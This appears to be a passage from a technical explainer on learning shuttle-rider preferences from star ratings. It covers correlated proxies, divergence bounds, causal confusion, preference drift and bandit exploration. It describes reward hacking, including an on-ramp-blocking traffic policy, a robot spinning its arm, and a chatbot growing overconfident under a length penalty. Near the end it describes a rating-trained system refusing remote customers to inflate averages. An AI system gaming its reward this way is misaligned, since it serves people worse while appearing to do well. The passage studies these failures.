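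The metrics in x can replace z if they meet two conditions:

- They must carry the information in z that matters to customers. Otherwise the dispatcher can't distinguish good rides from bad ones that have the same x.
- The relation between x and z must survive the new policy. Otherwise û(x) is the average of a mix of rides that no longer exists.

At a constant speed, physics guarantees that the correlation is tight and that it survives the new rule. More often, the correlation partly depends on how the base policy behaves. Wrongly assuming that it will survive is then the more dangerous mistake, because losing a tight correlation can make the new rule worse than the old one, while a loose correlation that survives only makes the dispatcher less effective. Tests on held-out ratings from the old service can't reveal this problem, because the correlation still holds there.

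### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this kind of failure into a definition. They call the function that a program optimises the *proxy reward*, R̃, and the one its designers care about the *true reward*, R. (The forest's predictions would be a proxy reward even if stars reported satisfaction perfectly.) R̃ is an *r-correlated proxy* if

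r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃)/(s.d. of R̃)] × [(R − mean of R)/(s.d. of R)]

is greater than zero. The average, means and standard deviations all refer to the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. For a policy π optimised for R̃, reward hacking then means

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The correlation requirement excludes functions that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy separates hacking from merely mediocre results. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an earlier definition counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scale, and almost no real proxy meets that condition. Their definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never produces.

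One of their test cases is a simulated motorway where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the traffic. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is reasonable. But a policy that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramp stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380, about 25 times as bad.

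Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the base policy's data contained hardly any information about what happens when they do. The shuttle's street detours are a milder case because they do appear in the training data, though rarely.

### How far a new policy can safely move

To judge how much a policy can change before a correlated proxy stops being trustworthy, we can use the lower bound on the improvement in true reward that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. We can derive the bound by splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that doesn't.

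1. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward T.
2. Write T = rP + √(1 − r²) × E. The remainder E also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has no correlation with P under the base policy.
3. Let g be the average of P under the new policy, which is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The true improvement is then r × g + √(1 − r²) × (average of E under the new policy).
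4. Let L be how many times as common a situation is under the new policy as under the base policy. The new average of E equals the base policy's average of L × E. Because E has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with P, this also equals the base policy's average of (L − 1 − gP) × E.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average can't be lower than −√(χ² − g²), where χ² is the base policy's average of (L − 1)².

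This gives

true improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The operator can measure g but not E, so the bound assumes that the new policy picks the situations where E is worst.

The quantity χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. For each kind of ride, we divide its new share of rides by its old share, subtract 1, and square the result. χ² is the average of these squares over the old rides. If street detours made up 5% of the old rides and the new rule raises their share to 10%, χ² is 0.05. If it raises their share to 50%, χ² is 4.3, because squaring gives large increases much more weight. If the new rule produces rides that never occurred before, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

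For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guaranteed change in true reward is as follows, again in standard deviations:

| Divergence χ² | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.46 | −0.37 |
| 5 | +0.03 | −1.23 |
| 10 | −0.41 | −2.10 |

The guarantee stays positive as long as χ² is below g²/(1 − r²). For a gain of one standard deviation (g = 1), that limit is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 but only 1.33 at 0.5. Since χ² can't be less than g², this gain requires a divergence of at least 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee is therefore positive only in the narrow range between 1 and 1.33. An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues reaches zero at the same divergence, so the newer one doesn't certify any additional policies, but it gives a more accurate worst case for each.

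The bound is pessimistic, since a real policy has no particular tendency to produce the worst remainder. It also depends on the correlation between the model's predictions and true satisfaction, which the operator can't determine from the ratings. Suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.64 with customers' stars. If half of the variance in the stars is random mood, the correlation with true satisfaction is about 0.9, and a gain of one standard deviation is safe up to a divergence of about 5. If all the unexplained variation comes from a metric that nobody recorded, the correlation is 0.64 and the limit is 1.7. The operator can't tell these cases apart from the data, because the effect of a missing factor looks the same as noise.

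### Causal confusion in learned rewards

The motorway designers chose a bad proxy by hand, but a program can also learn one from feedback. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of this problem. *Causal confusion* means that a model credits a feature that merely accompanies what people want. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, with answers generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

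| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked the failed robots above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the training algorithm. In the reaching task, the model's inputs included the speeds of the arm's joints, which had no effect on the true reward. In the training data, fast joints were slightly more common in good movements. The robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Removing such *distractor features* greatly improved performance, and the robot did worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in.

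A model can still fail after irrelevant features are removed. The feeding robot learned from the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is a relevant feature. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance was nearly always better. The optimised robot continued past the mouth and moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The model had learned the wrong relationship between signed distance and how good a movement was, and the training data had too few examples from the far side of the mouth to correct it.

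When Tien and colleagues added some randomness to the simulated judges' choices, accuracy on new comparisons stayed as high as before, but the robots performed far worse. This is a concern for any operator who learns from passengers' ratings, because those ratings are very noisy.

The experiment most like the shuttle's was another version of the feeding task, in which the reward model had no information about the food itself. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because it brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot with the same limited information, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. Since the robot could feed the patient well without observing the food, the failure came from the reward model, which needed to observe the food to learn what counted as successful feeding.

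A missing feature ruined the feeding robot but had almost no effect on the shuttle because the correlations in their data had different sources. In the feeding data, a spoon near the mouth usually had food on it because the demonstrated movements kept it there, but a new policy might not keep it there. On the campus, the road network tied distance to travel time, and a dispatcher can't change the roads, only how often vehicles use the fast ones.

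### Spurious features in newer reward models

The reward models used to train chatbots have the same problem. These models learn from people's judgements of answers and often give higher scores to longer ones, so chatbots trained on them become wordy. An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing answer length can shift the problem from length to overconfidence. They trained a small language model with penalties of three strengths, including zero, and did four training runs for each. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy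 at the original model's level. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give unhedged answers higher scores because they sound confident. There is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that redirected optimisation explains all of it, since a model that has to be brief may also have less room to work out an answer.

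Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of examples can certify such a fix. They construct four starting policies for which every measurement on the test data, including the true reward, is identical. After optimisation, the same correction succeeds cleanly with one policy and overcorrects with another. With the other two, it shifts the bias to a different feature, with a net benefit in only one case. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

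Better training may still help. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into a part meant to hold the causes of quality and a part for everything else. On mathematical answers, its rewards depended much less on length than those of other models, which gave longer answers lower rewards. But the theorem of Lamparth and colleagues shows that this kind of evidence from existing answers is insufficient. The improvement must also hold for the answers that an optimised chatbot writes.

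Lamparth and colleagues prove that researchers can detect a shift just by measuring the optimised policy's own behaviour, provided they know the true reward and which features to watch. For a shuttle, this means running the new rule for a while and recording stops, distance and anything else customers might dislike, as well as the predicted stars.

### Staying near the base policy

The bound suggests a direct remedy, which is to penalise divergence from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

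J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = (s.d. of R̃) × √(1 − r²),

so a less trustworthy proxy brings a larger penalty. To estimate the divergence, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's situations from the base policy's. In the motorway simulation, this raised the true reward from −2,280 to −1,150. Training on the true reward itself reached −930, so the cautious policy achieved 84% of the possible improvement.

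How well the penalty works depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers usually penalise a policy for acting differently from the base policy in a given situation. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but the small differences added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions gave a true reward of −74,800, slightly below the base policy's −72,600, while penalising differences in the situations and actions that actually occurred gave −47,600. A dispatcher that accepts slightly more detours at every request could cause a similar drift, with full vehicles and growing delays by mid-morning.

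The main drawback is that a policy close to a poor base policy can't be much better than it. In a pandemic simulation, the base policy scored −12.26 and training on the true reward reached −2.65. The best of the cautious policies scored −10.24, about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results also use the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it requires the true reward, which a real operator doesn't have.

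The penalty can also fail. When Tien and colleagues added one based on a discriminator, their robot did even worse because it also exploited the discriminator's errors. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained their discriminators too little, so some policies still entered situations that the base policy never reached.

### Optimising for the worst case

Liu and colleagues go further and maximise the lower bound itself, by searching for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with correlation r to the proxy. On the motorway, the worst case for their policy was 268 standard deviations below the base policy's average. For the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the penalty that the same r implies, it was about 51,000 standard deviations below.

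This is a very large relative gain, but a guarantee of "no worse than 268 standard deviations below the old policy" is useless to an operator. The worst case was also below the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulations and in a small gridworld, so the bound did not show that any of the four policies was an improvement, although all four did increase the true reward. Their true reward was higher than the earlier method's in the pandemic and diabetes simulations and lower in the other two environments. The newer method is the better choice for an operator worried about the worst case, but the evidence on average performance is mixed.

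The method also needs a value for r, and a wrong guess can produce a policy no better than the base policy. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy on the motorway, and only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 did in the diabetes simulation. They suggest estimating r from a sample of cases where the true reward is known. For a shuttle, that might mean interviewing a few dozen passengers in depth, which would give a rough estimate at best.

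Computing time is a smaller drawback. Training the discriminator more thoroughly increased the total from 7 to 37 hours for the diabetes simulation and from 5 to 10 hours for the motorway.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It produces less far-fetched worst cases and shows which features a policy is most exposed to, which could help an operator decide what to check. But its advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features that were absent during training, so it helps least when the problem is a missing metric.

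### Correcting the proxy with fresh feedback

The remedies so far accept the proxy's errors and try to limit the damage. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to remove the errors instead:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Run it alongside a reference policy, and ask people which of two outcomes they prefer.
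3. Fit a correction that, added to the original proxy, explains their answers.
4. Repeat with the corrected proxy.

The method changes the proxy as little as possible. If the proxy already ranks two outcomes correctly, training keeps the correction for both near zero. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, training lowers the value of the worse outcome rather than raising the value of the better one. This helps against reward hacking, where the proxy usually overrates something bad.

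In four simulations, including the motorway, this method matched or outperformed every alternative with the comparisons available. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and staying near the reference policy. The repaired policies outperformed the reference policy in all four, so fresh feedback can take a service further from its starting point than a penalty would allow. The method also worked when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

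The method needs a new round of feedback after every change, and someone has to experience the flawed policy before anyone can correct it. On a shuttle, passengers would have to sit through bad rides. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated their answers from the true reward because asking human experts would have cost too much, so it remains unclear how well the method works with feedback from real people. In the diabetes simulation, performance also got worse when they optimised the repaired reward for much longer.

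A correction also needs inputs that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, but the correction network had information about lockdowns and could learn to penalise them. The forest without distance lacks such inputs. After the switch to street detours, 20 new ratings of the 110-second rides would expose the problem, since the gap between the predicted 4.8 and the actual 3.0 would be about four times its standard error. But a forest retrained on those ratings would predict lower ratings for both path and street detours, and the dispatcher would start to avoid rides that customers like.

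The operator would do better to look at the rides the forest had overrated and notice that they all went by the street. Adding distance travelled to the metrics would separate the two kinds of detour, and the dispatch software can already calculate that distance from the route.

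## Unknown, mixed and changing preferences

Recording the distance travelled gives the forest better information about rides, but not about customers. An operator can be wrong about customers in four ways:

- They all want the same thing, and the operator doesn't know what it is.
- They want different things.
- What they want changes over time, which is a *preference shift*.
- They want the same as before but use the stars differently, for example because they have become stricter.

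Unknown, mixed and changing preferences need different remedies. If preferences are simply unknown, collecting more ratings solves the problem. If customers differ, more ratings only give a more precise average, which may suit nobody. Old ratings are misleading after preferences change, but if customers have only become stricter raters, those ratings are still good evidence of how they weigh waiting time against riding time.

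### One unknown preference

*Regret* is the rating lost by using one dispatch strategy instead of the best available one for the customers' true preference. We can calculate it from the average ratings that Miller and How report. For example, customers who cared about distance gave the ride-time strategy 4.97 stars, the highest of the five strategies, and the waiting-time strategy 3.51, so the waiting-time strategy has a regret of 1.46 for those customers.

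| Strategy | Ride | Wait | Service | Distance | Stops | Combined | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from ratings | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ride time | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Service time | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Least vehicle distance | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Waiting time | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 1.46 |

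The worst case matters most to an operator who doesn't know which population it will serve, and the learned rule has clearly the lowest worst-case regret. The margin is smaller without the stops column, where no fixed strategy had the right focus: the worst case is then 0.27 for ride time and 0.35 for service time, against 0.10 for the learned rule. The true regrets may be larger, because the benchmark is the best of only five strategies and a better one may exist.

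The low regret shows that the learned rule is robust to the operator's ignorance, but not that it can adapt, because a new forest was trained for each population.

The fixed strategies give a rough idea of how much ratings would fall if a forest stayed in use after its customers' preferences changed, since each forest did about as well as the strategy with the matching focus. If customers who cared about waiting began to care about distance, an old forest might earn about 3.51 stars where a retrained one would earn 4.96. The opposite change would lower ratings much less, because the ride-time strategy, which suits distance-minded customers best, still earns 4.42 stars from customers who care about waiting, only 0.25 less than a forest trained on them.

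Retraining also takes time. The simulated fleet needed 20 hours of service to collect the training data for a forest, with every customer leaving a rating. If only 30% of customers left one, as on Uber's Chicago trips, the fleet would need about 67 hours.

### Customers who differ

The simulated customers already differed somewhat, but the forest's inputs described only the rides, so it could learn at most the average rating for each kind of ride.

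An average is good enough if the dispatcher treats everybody alike. Let w be a rider's weight on waiting and m that rider's wait. Then

average of (w × m) = (average w) × (average m) + covariance of w and m.

If waits don't depend on who is waiting, the covariance is zero and only the average weight matters. Knowing individual riders helps only if the dispatcher makes the covariance negative by giving the long waits to patient riders. Suppose half the riders have a weight of 0.8 and half 0.2, and the average wait is 6 minutes. If everyone waits 6 minutes, the average dissatisfaction is 3.0. If the impatient riders wait 3 minutes and the patient ones 9, it falls to 2.1, although the total waiting time is the same.

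Adding up different people's satisfaction is a harder problem. Suppose the same bad detour lowers the ratings of riders in one group by three stars and those of riders in another by one. A dispatcher that maximises average stars then gives riders in the first group three times as much weight. It would send two mild raters on a detour rather than one harsh rater, because that loses two stars instead of three.

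Favoring the harsh raters is reasonable if they really suffer three times as much. But if they just use more of the scale, the mild raters get worse service because they rate more gently. We can't tell which is true from the ratings, because each rider's stars can be compared only with that rider's other ratings. Subtracting each rider's average doesn't help, since both groups start from the same rating and differ only in how far they drop below it.

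The operator could divide each rider's deviations by that rider's usual spread, which gives everyone about the same influence. But then a rider who misses a medical appointment because of a detour counts no more than one who is slightly bored. Choosing between these rules is an ethical decision that the operator can't settle with more data. Chatbot developers face the same decision. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes conflicts over how to combine preferences across people and situations as central to how they build training data.

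### Models of individual customers

A personal model needs far more data than a shared one, because each rider's ratings have to support it. The usual compromise is to start from the population average and move towards the individual as ratings arrive:

estimate = population average + n / (n + σ²/τ²) × (personal average − population average),

where n is the number of relevant ratings from that rider, σ is the noise in a single rating and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between riders. Suppose a long wait costs the average rider 1 star but costs one particular rider 2 stars on average. With σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the estimate for that rider is 1.28 after one long wait, 1.54 after three and 1.80 after ten. A decent shuttle service won't make the same person wait that long ten times, so it makes sense to personalise one or two weights and share the rest of the model.

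Some evidence suggests that personal models are worth the effort. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with 60 such choices per session. Neural networks trained on one person's answers predicted that person's other answers better than a language model trained on everybody's. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the shared model was of a different type (GPT-2) and was trained on half of the answers, while the personal models were trained on 80%.

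The quickest way to learn a new customer's preferences is to ask. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that keeps a written memory for each user and asks a question when the memory contains nothing relevant. They prove that k well-chosen questions, each with m possible answers, reduce the chance of a wrong action to at most about 1/mᵏ, so two questions with three answers each reduce it to at most about 1/9. A shuttle app could ask riders whether they are in a hurry. Asking would also catch preferences that depend on the occasion, as when a normally patient student has an exam in ten minutes.

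*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. It also proves that adding people's response times makes their preferences identifiable.

### Old and recent ratings

Suppose an operator wants to know the current average rating for rides with a 10-minute wait, and has 2,000 ratings from before a preference shift and 500 from after it. If the true average has moved by δ stars, pooling all the ratings biases the estimate by 0.8δ, because 80% of them predate the shift. Using only the new ratings removes this bias but makes the sampling error about 2.2 times as large (√(2,500/500)).

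With a standard deviation of 0.8 for single ratings, the typical errors in stars are:

| True shift | All ratings | New ratings only | Best mixture | Weight on old average in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 40% |
| 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.5% |

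Pooling and starting afresh are equally good when the shift is 0.04 stars. In general, they tie when the shift equals σ√(1/n_old + 1/n_new), which is one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so the old data can start to make the estimate worse well before the operator has good evidence that anything has changed.

The best mixture depends on the size of the shift, which the operator doesn't know. A common compromise is to give older ratings less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this for language models trained on people's comparisons. It multiplies each comparison's weight by γ raised to an exponent that grows with the comparison's age, where γ is slightly below 1. According to a summary in *Controllable AI* (2026), this bounds the regret, while the standard method, which doesn't discount old comparisons,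 gets worse as preferences drift.

For a shuttle with a steady flow of ratings, a daily γ of 0.9 halves a rating's weight in about a week. The estimate is then as precise as one from (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 19 equally weighted days of ratings, however long the service has been running. Raising γ to 0.98 increases this to 99 days, but a rating's weight then takes 34 days to halve, so the model responds to a real change about five times more slowly.

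Giving older ratings less weight can make predictions worse. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) tried many rates of decay on more than 100 million Netflix film ratings. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with none at all, even though users' tastes did change. Most users had rated few films, and their old ratings still helped show which films appeal to the same people.

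Koren's solution was to keep all the ratings and let only some parts of the model change over time:

predicted rating = overall average + film's level(t) + user's level(t) + match between the film and the user's taste(t).

The films' characteristics stay fixed, so a rating from years ago is as useful as a new one for learning them. A model of this kind with 10 dimensions of taste was more accurate than a simple static model with 200. Similarly, a shuttle operator could assume that the shape of the response to waiting is permanent and let only its weight drift. Reducing the influence of all older data is better when most of what the model has learned goes out of date at the same time.

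### Changed tastes and changed standards

People who rate the same kind of thing repeatedly may recalibrate their scale, which psychologists call *response shift*. For example, riders used to an excellent shuttle may give four stars to a ride they would once have given five. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this in their robot experiments. Early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is bad, their method uses several classes to distinguish bad from worse. As the robot improves, the method merges these into a single low class and adds new ones for better behaviour.

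In the ordered logit model, stricter customers have higher rating thresholds, while a preference shift changes the weights. We can see the difference by comparing two kinds of ride. Suppose 90% of rides with a 2-minute wait get five stars and the weight on waiting is 0.3 per minute.

| | Five stars after a 2-minute wait | Five stars after a 10-minute wait | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 45% | 11 |
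| Thresholds rise by 0.7 | 82% | 29% | 11 |
| Weight on waiting rises to 0.4 | 88% | 23% | 25 |

When customers become stricter, the percentage falls by 8 points for short waits and 16 for long ones. An operator who looked only at percentages would wrongly conclude that waiting had become more important. Using the odds ratio avoids this mistake, because it stays at 11 unless the weight on waiting changes.

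If only the thresholds have changed, the operator can use all 2,500 ratings to estimate the weights and fit separate thresholds for each period. But some changes are harder to classify. A rider who is used to 3-minute pickups may start to think of 6 minutes as long, while judging everything else as before. A dispatcher should treat this as a change in preferences, even though it could also be called a stricter standard, because it affects which ride the rider would rather have.

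Netflix's ratings contain a real case. In early 2004 the average suddenly rose from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations:

- New users with less refined taste had joined. Koren rejected this because the ratings of people who had joined before 2003 rose as well.
- Netflix had got better at matching people with films. The part of the model that measures this match began to rise steadily in early 2004, which supports the explanation.
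- People had started to rate everything more generously. The part that measures general levels jumped once at about the same time, so this probably happened too.

Koren suggested that Netflix may have changed its star labels, from something like "superb movie" to "loved it", but had no evidence of this. The analysis is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise in ratings to changed standards. But it can't fully isolate the effect of those standards, because anything that made people enjoy all films more would also raise the general level.

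### Real change and noise

A person's answers can change even when their preferences have not. Keswani and colleagues showed six of their kidney cases twice in every session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated case 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs.

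Some of this was probably noise, but people's preferences also seemed to change. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session usually predicted their answers less accurately as time passed. Other people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these cases from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

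A shuttle operator can at least estimate the noise by comparing a rider's ratings of similar rides within one week. If the rider's ratings of such rides in different months differ no more than those from a single week, they give no evidence that the rider's preferences have changed.

### Detecting a change

A simple drift detector compares predicted stars with actual stars on recent rides. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, a drop of δ stars reaches two standard errors after about (1.6/δ)² ratings. That is about 10 ratings for a drop of half a star and 256 for a tenth of a star. The operator should check each kind of ride separately, such as rides with long waits or frequent stops, because customers may become fussier about one kind and more relaxed about another, which could leave the average error at zero.

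Such a detector also raises false alarms, two or three a year if it checks every week with a limit of two standard errors. And a real alarm doesn't identify the cause, since a missing metric, a new mix of riders or a stricter standard can all make the predictions wrong.

It helps to assume from the start that change is possible. Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini (2020), in *Social Learning in non-stationary environments*, studied customers who read reviews of a service whose quality occasionally changes. The total loss from having to learn is at most proportional to

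ηT × ln(2/η),

where T is the number of customers and η is the chance of a change at each one. Since ηT is the expected number of changes, each change costs only a logarithmic amount.

Suppose each review shifts the log-odds that the service is good by 0.5. After 1,000 good reviews, a learner who believes quality never changes has log-odds of 500 and needs 1,000 bad reviews to return to even odds. A learner who allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of a change at each review can never exceed log-odds of about 6.9, so roughly 14 bad reviews are enough. The same arithmetic applies to an operator tracking a preference.

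Liang and colleagues prove an even more optimistic result, that their assistant makes at most about one mistake per change of preference if it updates after the first mistake. Without feedback after it acts, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. But the optimistic result assumes that the user states the right answer, as in "Actually, I like Sprite most now". A star rating doesn't do that, so a shuttle would need many more ratings.

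None of these methods can detect that customers have stopped minding something the shuttle avoids, such as 10-minute waits, because customers don't experience it and so can't rate it. The operator can notice when customers start to dislike something the shuttle often does, because their ratings fall.

### Learning while serving

The solution is to vary the service on purpose. *PREFER* (2026) tested this idea with a program that summarises product reviews for a simulated reader, whose interest gradually moved from one aspect of the product to another. Two versions of the program lagged behind the change, but the one that chose its material partly at random recovered better.

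In a *bandit problem*, a program repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on the one it chose. The name comes from slot machines, which are known as one-armed bandits. The program must balance *exploitation*, choosing what looks best now, against *exploration*, choosing something uncertain to learn more about it.

Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, study a version close to the shuttle's problem. Each option produces a score on several factors, and the user gives an overall rating equal to the weighted sum of those scores. The program sees the scores and the rating but not the weights. It works like this:

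1. Estimate each option's average scores from past results.
2. Estimate the user's weights by regressing the overall ratings on the scores.
3. Calculate each option's expected rating, then add one bonus if the program has rarely tried the option and another if the option would reveal a lot about the weights.
4. Choose the option with the highest total, observe the result and repeat.

The two bonuses can favor different options, because a good option may reveal little about the weights. Cao and colleagues assume that a user's weights fluctuate from one occasion to the next, and that the scores multiply these fluctuations. An option that scores 0.8 on everything therefore produces four times as much noise as one that scores 0.2. If the scores of both options vary equally, the program needs 16 times as many ratings of the better option to learn the weights equally well. Step 2 corrects for this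 by counting high-scoring results less.

For a shuttle, this depends on how the operator measures service. If the metrics are minutes of waiting and riding, worse rides have larger values and so produce more noise.

Cao and colleagues prove that the total regret grows roughly as D√T for D factors and T rounds, so the average regret per customer halves whenever the number of customers quadruples. If the options involve real trade-offs, any method that ignores preferences has a total regret proportional to T for some users, so it never improves. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the new method had much lower regret than the existing ones. However, the simulated users gave exact weighted sums, and rounding these to five stars would remove much of the information.

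### Sampling from what customers might want

Another method, *Thompson sampling*, needs no explicit bonuses. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible preference weights, draws one set of weights from it at random for each decision, and acts as if that set were correct.

In the example of the shuttle with two waiting passengers, collecting one of them now is better if the weight on waiting is above 0.47. Suppose the operator's estimate of that weight is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A weight drawn at random from this estimate is above 0.47 about 60% of the time, so the shuttle collects her now that often and tries the other plan in the remaining cases. When more ratings have reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, it collects her now 91% of the time. If the true weight is 0.50, each exploratory choice is only 0.5 weighted minutes worse, because the two plans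 are nearly tied.

*GREAT-ESDD* (Lischka, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a simulated parcel service in Seattle. Each customer could choose home delivery, one of four pickup points or no delivery, and the program set the prices. It had to learn five numbers, including how much customers disliked paying and how much they disliked travelling to a pickup point. These customers disliked 10 extra minutes of travel as much as paying about $2.14 more.

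With 200 customers a day, the program's total profit passed that of a flat $7 price within three to five days. Its five estimates took about 50 days to settle and were still only approximately right. The program could set good prices before then because they depend mainly on the ratios between the five numbers, and in one of the two simulations it estimated those ratios more accurately than the numbers themselves. A dispatcher has the same advantage, since it only needs to know how customers weigh waiting time against riding time.

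Even with perfect knowledge of the customers, variable prices earned only about $14 a day more than the flat price, on a daily profit of about $640. The problem was easier than a real one because all the customers shared one fixed preference and the program was given the correct form of the choice model.

### Exploring again after a change

Ordinary bandit methods explore less and less as they become more certain, which is right only if preferences stay the same. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, prove that no fixed rate of exploration works well both when preferences are stable and when they shift. Their program adjusts the rate for each user by tracking its recent prediction errors:

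new error level = 0.3 × old error level + 0.7 × latest error.

If the level is 0.10 and the next prediction is wrong by 0.50, the level rises to 0.38 and the program explores almost four times as strongly for that user. When its predictions improve, the program goes back to choosing what looks best.

The program also forgets selectively. If a user who liked short answers begins to prefer long ones, and a prediction is unexpectedly bad as a result, the program becomes less certain about the features of the answer that caused the error. It keeps what it has learned about unrelated features, such as formality.

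Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. One person might give a response 85 out of 100 while another gives it 40. The preference shifts were artificial. With moderate shifts, their method scored 4 points out of 100 higher than always choosing the predicted best option, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that stopped learning before the shift scored 48.0, worse than choosing at random (53.7).

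The program reacts quickly because 70% of the error level comes from the latest rating, but this also makes one bad mood look much like a change of taste. The program increased its uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, and some of those increases must have been responses to noise. A false alarm does little harm if it makes a chatbot's answer slightly worse, but on a shuttle it may make someone wait an extra 10 minutes.

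An operator could limit how much exploration lowers ratings by choosing at random only between plans with nearly equal predicted ratings. The random choice would also remove the correlation between long waits and rush hour, so the resulting ratings would be better evidence about waiting itself. But near-ties rarely include a plan with a very low predicted rating. To find out whether customers have stopped minding something they used to hate, the operator will have to ask them or occasionally try it.

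## What happens when a system is trained to earn high ratings

A manager whose bonus depends on stars has a reason not to try something that customers used to hate, because it will probably lower ratings for a while. A program trained to earn high ratings has the same incentive. Ratings are now its target as well as evidence about satisfaction, and it can raise them without serving anyone better. It can affect who leaves a rating, give people what pleases them at the moment they rate, or change what they know and do beforehand. Each of these can lead to reward hacking, even if the rating model predicts stars perfectly.

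### Turning away difficult customers

In the simulation by Miller and How, a refused customer always gives one or two stars, so every refusal counts against the dispatcher. In a live service, refused customers may never see the rating screen.

Suppose 100 people request a ride. Eighty of them travel between busy stops and would give an average of 4.8 stars. The other 20 are at a remote stop and would give 3 stars because of the long wait, but they would still rather ride than walk.

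| | Serve everyone | Refuse the 20 at the remote stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average if refused customers give 2 stars | 4.44 | 4.24 |
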